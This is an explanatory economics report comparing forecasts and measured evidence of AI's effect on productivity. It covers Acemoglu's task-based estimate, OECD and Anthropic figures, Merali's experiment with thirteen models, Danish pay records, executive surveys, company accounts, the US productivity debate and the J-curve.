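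Both of those inputs are open to doubt. Anthropic notes that earlier trials found smaller savings, and in one case a slowdown. Claude can't see the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends. People also tend to bring Claude the jobs where they expect it to help, and the calculation assumes it would help as much with every other instance of the same task. Anthropic compared Claude's time estimates with the recorded durations of 1,000 software jobs and found a correlation of 0.44, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is a fair test of whether Claude can tell long jobs from short ones, but not of the 80% time saving.

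The calculation also assumes that AI's abilities stay fixed for ten years, which lowers the estimate rather than raising it. Anthropic says the figure is not a prediction and could turn out to be roughly a lower bound.

In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and corrected for two of the weaknesses. Claude sometimes fails, so the company multiplied each task's saving by how often Claude succeeded at it. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and to 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic then allowed for tasks that depend on one another. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that tasks AI speeds up are poor substitutes for those it doesn't, the estimate falls to between 0.7 and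 0.9 points without the correction for failures. Applying both corrections gives 0.8 for the app and 0.6 for business software, which are within the OECD's range for labor productivity.

The elasticity could also be higher. If workers can concentrate on the tasks AI does best, an elasticity of 1.5 raises the estimate to between 2.2 and 2.6 points. That assumption may suit a freelancer who can turn down other work better than it suits a teacher.

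Which tasks are counted affects the result even more than either correction. The January estimate includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. Anthropic chose 200 because that cutoff reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the match between the two estimates is not independent confirmation.

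### An experiment with thirteen models

Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates both assume that AI will not improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, by the Yale economist Ali Merali, tries to measure how much each new model adds to productivity.

Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific, after a screening test that excluded about 90% of applicants. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on a financial expansion, analyzing a product test or evaluating a supplier's contract. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Some participants worked without AI, and Merali randomly assigned each of the others one of thirteen models of different ages and sizes. Experienced professionals graded the results, and a good grade doubled the $15 payment.

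Across all thirteen models, people with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, a measure of how much acceptable work they finished. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali attributes a little over half of that to more computing power in training and the rest to better methods, but the data are too noisy to be confident about the split.

The time needed for analysis and writing tasks fell 10.7% a year. For tasks that required people to work across several programs, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the time fell 4.8% a year, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Participants used plain chatbots that could not operate other software, so this result is weak evidence about the AI agents that companies were using in 2026.

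On the analysis and writing tasks, people using AI earned average grades of about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they had, while the strongest models working alone averaged above 6, so people made the strongest models' work worse. An estimate that counts only how much faster people work with AI leaves out what companies could gain by letting AI finish some of these tasks alone.

To get a national figure, Merali starts from Acemoglu's formula and the 81%. If time per task keeps falling by 8% a year, then after five years a task will take 66% as long as it does now, and a worker with AI will produce 175% more than one without it. Merali takes this midpoint as the average for the decade and calculates:

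0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

Merali uses Acemoglu's exposure share and the labor share from Acemoglu's 2024 draft, but leaves out the 23%, the share of exposed tasks on which AI would be worth its cost. Merali assumes that AI will be worth its cost on all of them, because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's pay. Restoring the 23% would lower the result to 4.6%. The rest of the gap with Acemoglu's estimate comes mainly from using 175% in place of 27%.

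A gain of 175% is also far too large for Hulten's theorem to hold. Labor on the exposed tasks makes up only 11.3% of the economy's costs (0.199 × 0.57). If AI did all of that work for free and people kept buying the same mix of goods, the economy would produce about 13% more, which is less than Merali's 20%. Reaching 20% requires buyers to shift heavily toward whatever AI makes cheaper, with an elasticity of substitution of 2. The 175% gain would raise output by about 12% with an elasticity of 1, or 8% with a fixed mix of goods. Using the tenth year instead of the fifth would raise the 12% to about 18%, so 20% is not absurd, but it requires several optimistic assumptions at once.

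Merali may also count some gains twice. To calculate yearly progress, Merali gives people without AI the same date as a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% could reflect the jump from no AI to any AI, which the 81% already includes.

| Estimate | Work sped up | Share where AI comes into use | Gain per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of tasks | 23% | 27% less labor | 0.66% |
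| OECD, low | Baseline exposure | 23% | 30% more output | About 2.5% |
| OECD, high | Wider exposure | 40% | 30% more output | About 6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 11% of wages | 100% | 80% less time | About 11% |
| *Scaling Laws* | 20% of tasks | 100% | 175% more output | About 20% |

### The case against Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's 23% is the easiest of his inputs to challenge. It comes from research on computer vision (AI that interprets images) that compared the cost of building and running such systems with the wages they would save. A bakery that wanted a camera to spot bad loaves would have had to pay for a system trained on its own bread, and few tasks are big enough to justify that cost. A language model can draft an email without such training, and the same subscription covers hundreds of other tasks. The 23% is therefore probably too low for office work, though Acemoglu had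 little better evidence when he wrote.

The figure is easier to defend if it stands for everything that slows adoption, including the cost of connecting AI to a company's records and checking what it produces. Imas cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI, but expects companies to overcome that problem fairly soon. The price of AI also still matters, since a 30% rise removed a third of AI's value in McKinsey's October 2026 analysis.

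Critics also object that Acemoglu holds AI's abilities fixed. His exposure ratings date from 2023, and his savings estimates come from a call center assistant that ran on GPT-3 and from ChatGPT in its first months. Acemoglu answers that the easy tasks come first, so later gains should be smaller. Evidence from real jobs partly supports him, because savings there are usually smaller than in set tasks. But Merali's participants saved more time with newer models, and software agents raised developers' output much more than autocomplete had. The 0.66% is a reasonable estimate of what the tools of 2023 would add if they never improved, but it is much harder to defend as an upper limit for the decade, which is how Acemoglu presents it.

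*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important parts. Past technologies did much of their good by creating new kinds of work and products, which Hulten's theorem can't capture. Acemoglu replies that new tasks are not always good for society. For example, companies might use AI to design algorithms that manipulate people online, and the revenue would raise GDP.

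The essay's main example of what is missing is research. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if AI let more fields make discoveries with computing power. Acemoglu sets this possibility aside because he considers large scientific effects unlikely within ten years. He was judging the models of 2024, and AI has since become far more useful in research, though discoveries still take time to reach factories and hospitals. US TFP has grown by a little under 1% a year since the early 2000s. Doubling that rate for a decade, even with no time saved on office work, would make TFP almost 10% higher than otherwise, roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate.

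## Gains recorded in worker records, company surveys and national statistics

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by late 2026 companies had had about four years to turn faster tasks into higher output. Researchers have looked for that increase in pay records, surveys of managers and staff, company accounts and national statistics. Some found gains of several percent and others found none, partly because some sources can reveal much smaller effects than others.

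A 1% productivity gain in the call center that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied would mean one extra issue resolved in every 50 hours of an agent's work, which nobody there would notice. The same gain across the United States would equal about eight months of productivity growth at the pace of the 2010s.

### Danish pay records

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations in Denmark that are highly exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. The study, which Imas summarizes, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

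Humlum and Vestergaard compared the change among people who took up AI with the change among people who didn't, a method called difference-in-differences that the call center study also used. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found effects on earnings, wages and hours that were close to zero, and they could rule out any above 2%.

In firms that provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work, 28% used it daily, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. If that 19% saved at least an hour of an eight-hour day, the average saving across workers in those firms would be at least 2.4% of working time. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, the rise would have been around the smallest the study could detect.

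The study rules out large gains in pay but is much weaker evidence about output. Employers may keep a gain as profit, or staff may work at an easier pace, and neither would change recorded pay or hours. The study could not detect a 1% gain even if workers received all of it as pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes in what people do. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted AI. Users were also more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched, but they were too few to affect average earnings. Staffing and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. The records end in December 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

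Using US payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers by September 2025, and in August 2026 they reported a gap of 19%. This could be an early sign of a productivity gain, if companies are producing as much as before with fewer junior workers. But Morgan Frank and coauthors found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and coauthors respond that the link between AI exposure and employment in their data becomes statistically clear only in 2024, which fits AI better. Payroll records don't measure output, so they can't show whether productivity rose.

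### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms were using AI, according to Imas, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Those answers are compatible with a real average gain. A typical company's sales and staffing shift by several percent a year for other reasons, so an executive whose firm gained 1% from AI would probably answer "no effect". If 80% of firms gained nothing and the other 20% gained 5% each, the average gain would still be 1%. Many respondents also had little direct experience with AI, since a quarter never used it and average use was 1.5 hours a week.

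The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, increasing output by 0.8% and reducing employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from employing fewer people. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *AI, productivity, and work*, tried to get a more precise figure by asking 734 senior finance executives at US companies directly how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated the productivity gain that those two answers imply. A company that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.2% fewer staff has an implied gain of about 1.2%.

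The implied gain averaged about 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts for 2026 implied 1.8%. The 2025 gain was roughly 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives' direct answers were consistently higher than the implied gains. Baslandze and colleagues think some gains take time to reach revenue and others improve quality without raising sales. The executives may also overestimate AI's help, as METR's programmers did when they felt faster but worked more slowly.

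The implied figure isn't an independent check, because it also depends on executives' judgment of how much revenue they owe to AI. The executives attributed their gains mainly to better products and reaching more customers, and only secondarily to cutting costs, so some of the added revenue may have come at competitors' expense, as with the online retailer's chatbot.

### Minutes saved, by workers' own account

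In a 2024 survey that Imas describes, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 23% of working-age Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Users reported saving 5 to 6% of their work hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, that is about 1.4% of working time, or under seven minutes a day.

The share of work hours saved by AI has grown since. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 56,000 workers in the United States and six European countries in two rounds, in mid-2025 and early 2026. In the United States, 37% had used AI for work in the past week and saved an average of 6.1% of their work time, equal to 2.3% of all work hours. The share grew almost entirely because more people used AI, as the saving per user barely changed.

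According to the same survey, Americans spend about 5% of their working hours using AI and say it saves them another 2.3%. Work that would have taken 7.3 hours therefore takes 5, a saving of just over 30%. That is close to what the set-task experiments found, so workers' reports are at least believable for the tasks on which they use AI. The national figure is small mainly because those tasks take up little of the working week.

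The St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used workers' reports of time saved to estimate that generative AI had raised US labor productivity by up to 1.1 to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. A survey with thousands of respondents can detect an average saving well below 1%, but a large sample reduces only random error. If most people overestimate their savings in the same way, a survey of 56,000 will be as biased as a survey of 500. The estimate also depends on how much of the saved time goes into other work, which a survey about minutes saved can't measure.

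### Company accounts

Company accounts record sales, staff and profit whether or not anyone thinks AI affected them. Using data on more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024, Iñaki Aldasoro and coauthors estimated that adopting AI raises labor productivity by 4% on average, as Imas reports.

Successful firms have more money to spend on new technology, so simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would overstate AI's effect on productivity. To avoid this, Aldasoro and coauthors matched European firms with comparable US firms and used the US firms' AI adoption to predict the European firms' adoption. A European firm's success can't cause its US counterparts to buy AI, so this method removes much of the bias. Some may remain, because an industry boom in Europe and the US would raise both AI adoption and sales per worker.

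The 4% gain applies only to firms that adopted AI. If those firms employed a third of the workforce, the gain across all firms would be about 1.3%. The data cover all kinds of AI, and generative AI wasn't available for most of the period. Workers in the adopting firms earned more, unlike the Danish chatbot users. The firms did not employ fewer people.

Aldasoro and coauthors estimate that each extra percentage point of spending on staff training added 5.9 points to the productivity gain from AI. That is more than the average effect of adopting AI, but it may partly reflect other strengths of firms that train their staff well.

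An earlier study by Tania Babina and coauthors measured companies' investment in AI up to 2018 by the share of AI specialists on their staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with about 20% higher sales and 18% more employees over eight years, but no change in sales per worker. The companies used AI to develop more products, and they hired people to make and sell them. Measuring sales alone would therefore have wrongly suggested a large productivity gain from AI.

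The most pessimistic reading of company accounts comes from the investment firm Apollo, whose *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* (October 2026) describes the financial payoff outside technology as zero. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, compared the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. According to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026), inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins were both rising for the seven and flat for the rest. In July, Fortune (2026) reported earlier figures from Slok showing that margins rose from about 15% to 25% for the seven between early 2023 and early 2026 and stayed at about 10% for the others.

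Flat margins are weak evidence that AI isn't helping. If every company in an industry cuts its costs, competition pushes prices down and customers get the benefit. Even if a company kept the whole gain, its margin would change little. If wages are 30% of sales and profit is 10%, a 1% rise in output per hour reduces the labor needed by about 1% and raises the margin to 10.3%, well within normal quarterly variation.

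The rise among the seven is also weak evidence of productivity gains, because several of them sell AI chips and computing power. Part of their revenue comes from other companies' spending on AI, which can grow quickly before those companies have gained anything from it.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered*, reports a broader analysis of US companies by Jeremy Pearce of the New York Fed. He found that public companies' inflation-adjusted revenue per worker grew 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.7% a year in the previous decade. Operating margins rose from about 16% to 18%. Pearce weighted margins by sales, so the largest companies count most, and the seven may account for much of the rise. Revenue per worker also rises when a company outsources its call center, because it keeps the sales but has fewer employees, even if the contractor's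 staff work as before.

### Industries that use more AI

Comparing whole industries avoids some of these problems, because statisticians measure an industry's output after subtracting what it buys from others. Bick and colleagues checked whether productivity grew faster where AI adoption was higher. Across 29 European countries, they compared each industry with the same industry elsewhere and with other industries in the same country. An extra 10 percentage points of AI adoption was associated with 2.2 to 5.2 points more productivity growth since 2022. Across 18 broad US industries, the figure was 2.9 points after removing each industry's 2015–2019 trend.

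The link between AI adoption and productivity growth across industries is too strong for AI to explain all of it. About 40% of US workers use AI, so if each 10 points of adoption added 2.9 points of growth, AI would have lifted national productivity about 12% above its trend. At its average pace since 2019, US productivity grows by only about 7% in three years. Either something else held back every industry at once, or industries that would have done well anyway adopted more AI. Bick and colleagues caution that three years is a very short period and that using broad industries leaves few cases to compare.

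Two Kansas City Fed studies examined how widely industries share in the gains. The Kansas City Fed (2026) ranked industries from the most negative contribution to productivity growth to the most positive, then added up the contributions in that order. For growth since 2022, the running total stays below zero until it covers about 64% of the economy, so the remaining 36% supplied all of the net gain. Gains were more evenly shared before the pandemic. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found faster growth in industries that use more AI, but concluded that AI adoption explains little of the change in where national growth comes from.

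### The dispute over US productivity growth

The latest official figures are strong. According to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) dated December 8, output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Longer periods give a steadier view:

| Period | Growth in US labor productivity, % a year |
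|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9 |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since the end of 2019 than it did in the 2010s. Output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been with growth of 1.5% a year. But the growth rate has only returned to the postwar average, and it picked up almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

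A 1% gain from AI spread over three years would add about 0.3 points to annual growth, which would be hard to find in national productivity figures. In November, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave growth over the past year as 2.1%, and a few weeks later the agency revised that to 2.4%, a change as large as the AI effect. The figure for the single quarter rose from 3.6% to 4.9%.

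Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the call center study, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity was now visible in the national data. New figures had lowered the count of US jobs by about 403,000, while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7% at the end of 2025, implying more output per worker. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. In a passage quoted by the technology news site Slashdot, he calls productivity measures "famously volatile" and wants several more periods of growth before declaring a new trend. Ma (2026) cites Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who saw a large contribution from AI because output in the information and communications sector kept rising while its employment fell.

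Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had been skeptical but changed his mind in March 2026. He compared the data with a forecast from just before the pandemic by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, and found productivity 2.2% above it. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) reports that in July Furman thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or about a tenth of the 5% extra. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, Furman calls the signs of AI in productivity "debatable and not large".

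Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure, but with more doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They expect large and lasting effects later. Their analysis dates mostly from June 2026, so it misses the strong third quarter.

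Other economists have suggested what those earlier causes were. Syverson (2026) notes that productivity growth sped up when AI investment was still tiny, at about the same time as Americans began changing jobs and starting businesses more often. New firms and better-matched workers can raise output per hour for years. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, points to employers who kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let them go, which raises output per worker without any new technology. That explanation becomes less convincing each year that productivity growth continues, because a company can shed its spare workers only once.

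Data centers add to the capital behind each American worker, which raises labor productivity even if nobody uses AI well, but does not raise TFP. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that TFP did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that it fell in early 2026. AI added only about 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, according to the Penn Wharton model.

Spending on data centers also raises GDP, and people often mistake this for a productivity gain. Using the Fed's model of the economy, Furman estimated that the building boom has raised US GDP by 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. These estimates exclude any gain from using AI.

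The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Furman's half a point and the Fed economists' "small" could describe the same number, and they mainly disagree about whether faster growth in 2025 and 2026 marks the start of something larger. As a rough check, the 0.6% implied by executives' reports for 2025 would be nearly half of the difference between Brynjolfsson's 2.7% and the earlier average of 1.4%, so a noticeable contribution from AI that year is plausible. The executives' forecast of 1.8% for 2026 looks too high, at least for the whole economy, because productivity grew 2.4% over the latest four quarters, which would leave only 0.6% for every other source of growth.

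### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest why a powerful technology might at first appear to do nothing. Staff at a company adopting it spend time learning it, reorganizing their work and putting the company's records in order. Statisticians count those hours as labor but don't count the result as output, so measured productivity dips and later climbs above where it started, in a J-shaped curve.

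Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a day. The company has four of them redesign its processes around AI, so output falls to 96 and measured productivity drops 4%. A year later, all 100 are back at their usual work and produce 106 units with AI's help. Measured productivity rises by more than 10%, although the true improvement is 6%. The statistics understate progress during the investment and overstate it afterward. For computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting this hidden investment would put the level of total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure.

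Furman places today's companies at different points on this curve. Some have put many people on AI projects and have become less productive for now. Most haven't yet used AI on any scale, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Brynjolfsson believes the US economy as a whole is moving from the investment phase to the harvest phase.

A small amount of unmeasured investment would be enough to hide a 1% productivity gain, which is 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Americans spend about 5% of their working hours using AI, or two hours a week on average, so the gain would disappear from the statistics if they spent a fifth of that time learning and experimenting. However, Baslandze and colleagues found that companies spend little on AI per employee, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Companies that have invested so little may not see much return later.

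Slok doubts the comparison with computers. In Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, he argues that a later upswing depends on how much value AI creates, which he considers an open question.

The J-curve's weakness is that it fits almost any disappointing result. It predicts falling TFP during the investment phase, so Mihov's negative figure could mean either that a boom is coming or that the technology isn't working. It also has no fixed timetable. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and he didn't say they had appeared there until 2000. If AI took as long, national data couldn't refute the J-curve until the mid-2030s.

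Data on individual companies could test the theory much sooner. If it is right, a company's productivity should dip after it adopts AI and then overtake that of similar companies, and those that adopted in 2023 should recover before those that adopted in 2025. A researcher would need adoption dates. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023, but in November 2025 it changed the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. Bick and colleagues estimate that adoption is about five times as high under the broader definition, so a researcher who ignored the change would date many firms' adoption far too late.

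A second test would measure the hidden investment directly, by asking companies how many hours staff spend on training and reorganization and counting those hours as output. If the hidden investment fully explains the dip in productivity, this correction should remove it, and any remaining dip would have another cause.

Bick and colleagues repeated their European comparison for 2015 to 2019 as a placebo test, because generative AI can't have raised productivity before it existed. If the industries that now use AI heavily were already pulling ahead in those years, their later lead would be poor evidence for AI. The national pickup began around 2020, so it must have at least one cause other than generative AI. Syverson adds that AI may be contributing now, and that it becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the faster growth lasts. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of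 High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares the present mixed signals with those of the early 1990s, a few years before the computer boom became clear.

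## How the forecasts compare with the gains so far

Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity run into the 2030s, and the records cover about four years, so it is too early to say which forecast will be most accurate. But there is already evidence for or against several of their assumptions.

### One scale for the forecasts

A gain of 0.66% over ten years is hard to compare with a gain of $4.4 trillion a year, so the table below gives each forecast as the average percentage points AI adds to annual productivity growth. Labor productivity and TFP have separate columns.

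The table includes two newer OECD estimates. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the OECD's model from the United States to the rest of the G7. They expect the biggest gains in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance and software, make up about a quarter of the economy, compared with about 15% in Italy and Japan. The same group gives a TFP range for the United States in a companion review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025). The table takes McKinsey's US figure from the trade news site CFO Dive.

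| Forecast | Where and when | Labor productivity, points a year | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US, ten years | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | US, to 2035 | Not given | 0.15 |
| Goldman Sachs, official forecast | US, 2027 to 2034 | About 0.25 | Not given |
| McKinsey | World, 2023 to 2040 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Not given |
| CFO Dive, citing McKinsey | US, to 2040 | 0.7 | Not given |
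| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Italy and Japan, ten years | 0.2 to 0.8 | Not given |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | US, ten years | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | US and UK, ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 (US) |
| Anthropic, with both corrections | US, ten years | 0.6 to 0.8 | Not given |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | Not given | 0.07 to 1.24 |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | US, ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 | Not given |
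| Anthropic, first estimate | US, ten years | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| *Scaling Laws* | US, ten years | Not given | 1.8 |

In studies that give both measures, the labor productivity figure is about one and a half times the TFP figure. Goldman Sachs' labor productivity figure of 1.5 is therefore 15 times Acemoglu's estimate on the same measure, and 21 times his TFP figure.

McKinsey published one of the most quoted large estimates, but its forecast for a set period is among the more cautious. Its range of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points overlaps the OECD's 0.4 to 0.9 for the United States and contains the 0.2 to 0.4 that the OECD expects across the G7 if adoption is slow. The ranges are only loosely comparable because McKinsey's covers the whole world, including poor countries that will probably adopt AI later. But McKinsey's US figure of 0.7 is also near the middle of the OECD's US range.

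McKinsey's estimated gain of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion is roughly 2 to 4% of world GDP, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year if spread over the 17 years to 2040. McKinsey compared the total with the United Kingdom's GDP of $3.1 trillion, which makes it sound enormous because the gain is for the whole world. CFO Dive noted at the time that McKinsey had not specified a time frame. Much of the apparent gap between consultancies and economists comes from people quoting this undated total as if it were a forecast.

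The forecasts still differ widely. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth during the 1990s boom. AI's contribution would be similar in the OECD's most optimistic scenario and about a tenth as large in Acemoglu's estimate.

### What anyone can check by late 2026

An estimate of potential value with no date can't be tested, because incomplete adoption can explain any shortfall. Goldman Sachs' forecast of 1.5 points has a similar problem, because its ten years start only when about half of businesses have adopted AI. Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, reports that 71% of the firms in the four-country executive survey were using AI in early 2026, up from 61% a year before. The ten years have started by that measure, but not by the narrower question that the US Census Bureau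 asked until November 2025, which gives an adoption rate several times lower.

Acemoglu's and the OECD's forecasts end in the mid-2030s. A few others end in 2030, including PwC's forecast of 14% of world GDP and McKinsey's of $2.9 trillion for the United States. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes another, by Erkan Erdem and Dileep Birur, in which rapid adoption adds $2.48 trillion to US GDP by that year.

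Earlier forecasts based on lists of tasks and jobs give some reason for caution. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, and Hazan reports that Frey now considers the timeline too aggressive. Anthropic cites a prominent study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

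Adoption is the forecast input with the clearest early result, and forecasters underestimated it. The OECD's 2024 study assumed that 23 to 40% of US companies would use AI after ten years. A year later, Filippucci and colleagues raised the range to between 30% and about 60% for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany, based on how electricity, computers and mobile phones spread. For France, Italy and Japan, they assumed 15 to 50% by 2034. According to Hazan, the share of European firms using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years, already above the 15% low end. The OECD counts only regular use in core business functions, so the figures may not be exactly comparable.

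The assumed gain per task has held up better. Acemoglu used a 27% saving in labor, the OECD a 30% rise in output, and the Penn Wharton model, as Fruits and Stout describe it, a 25% saving in labor cost that rises to 40% as tools improve. Workers in the Bick survey reported saving about 30% of their time on tasks they did with AI, while call center agents saved 13% and developers at three companies 21%. A gain of 25 to 30% was a fair guess for the tools of 2023 to 2025, though slightly high for the measured cases. Anthropic's 80% is much higher than any workplace experiment has found.

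Contrary to Adhikari's argument in *The AI Productivity Gap* (2026), this one input can't explain the whole sixteenfold gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates. Acemoglu's assumption that AI is cost-effective for only 23% of exposed tasks accounts for a factor of about four by itself.

A steady gain of 0.1 to 0.6 points a year since the start of 2023 would have added 0.4 to 2.2% to productivity by autumn 2026. The St. Louis Fed's estimate of up to 1.1 to 1.3% for the United States falls inside that range, and so does Furman's half a point. Acemoglu's pace would have added about 0.4% to labor productivity by now and about 1% over the decade, so if the St. Louis Fed is right, the United States has already gained as much as he expects over the decade. That estimate is doubtful, though. Hazan reports the same bank's finding that productivity ran about 1.9 points above its pre-pandemic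 trend in the first two and a half years after ChatGPT, from all causes. AI would then explain more than half of the excess, which seems too much for a pickup that began before ChatGPT. Still, new technologies usually spread slowly at first and faster later, so even Furman's lower figure suggests that the decade's gain will exceed Acemoglu's estimate.

Goldman Sachs' official forecast is that AI will add 0.1 points in 2027, so it cannot be tested yet. The forecast is consistent with Hatzius's statement in early 2026, quoted by Hazan, that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025.

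Finance executives' expectations for 2026 look too high so far. Their answers implied that AI's contribution would triple from 0.6% to 1.8%, which should have sped up national productivity growth by about a percentage point, and it hasn't. Other sources of growth may have slowed at the same time, and the executives can't report on the full year until 2027. The four-country survey found a lower expectation, 1.4% over three years, which is more consistent with growth so far.

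### Whether exposure scores find the right jobs

Most of these forecasts start from exposure scores, usually those of Eloundou and colleagues, who count a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the scores are based on a 2023 model and an American list of tasks, and that each limitation makes the other worse.

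The scores predict who uses AI fairly well. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) compared them with survey answers from workers in 141 occupations, where the share using generative AI at work ranged from 5 to 87%. The correlation was 0.73, so the scores account for about half of the variation in use. Dominski and colleagues' own score for pre-ChatGPT machine learning had no correlation with use, which shows that a score can fail this test.

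Exposure predicts AI use partly because exposed jobs are mostly computer jobs. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that, among 5,762 workers, the link between exposure and reported AI use shrank by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.149, after accounting for the other technology each person used at work.

Anthropic checked the scores against Claude conversations and found that 97% of observed use was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for AI. This test is weaker than it sounds because a large share of Claude's conversations involve computing work, and Eloundou and colleagues rated 94% of that work as feasible. Almost any pattern of use would therefore have scored well.

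Anthropic's other, more useful comparison counted a feasible task as covered if Claude users did it often enough for work, with half weight when a person and Claude did it together. Only 33% of computing work was covered, compared with the 94% rated feasible. Approving a prescription refill, for example, is rated fully exposed, but Anthropic never saw Claude do it. The 33% probably overstates how much of the work Claude does, because many people may still do covered tasks by hand. On the other hand, the count leaves out work done with ChatGPT or Copilot.

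The scores are much worse at predicting where jobs change. Anthropic found that a 10-point rise in coverage was associated with 0.6 points less job growth in the US government's projections to 2034. It found no such link for Eloundou's scores alone. The government's projections are also forecasts, so agreement with them is only weak evidence that coverage predicts actual changes in jobs.

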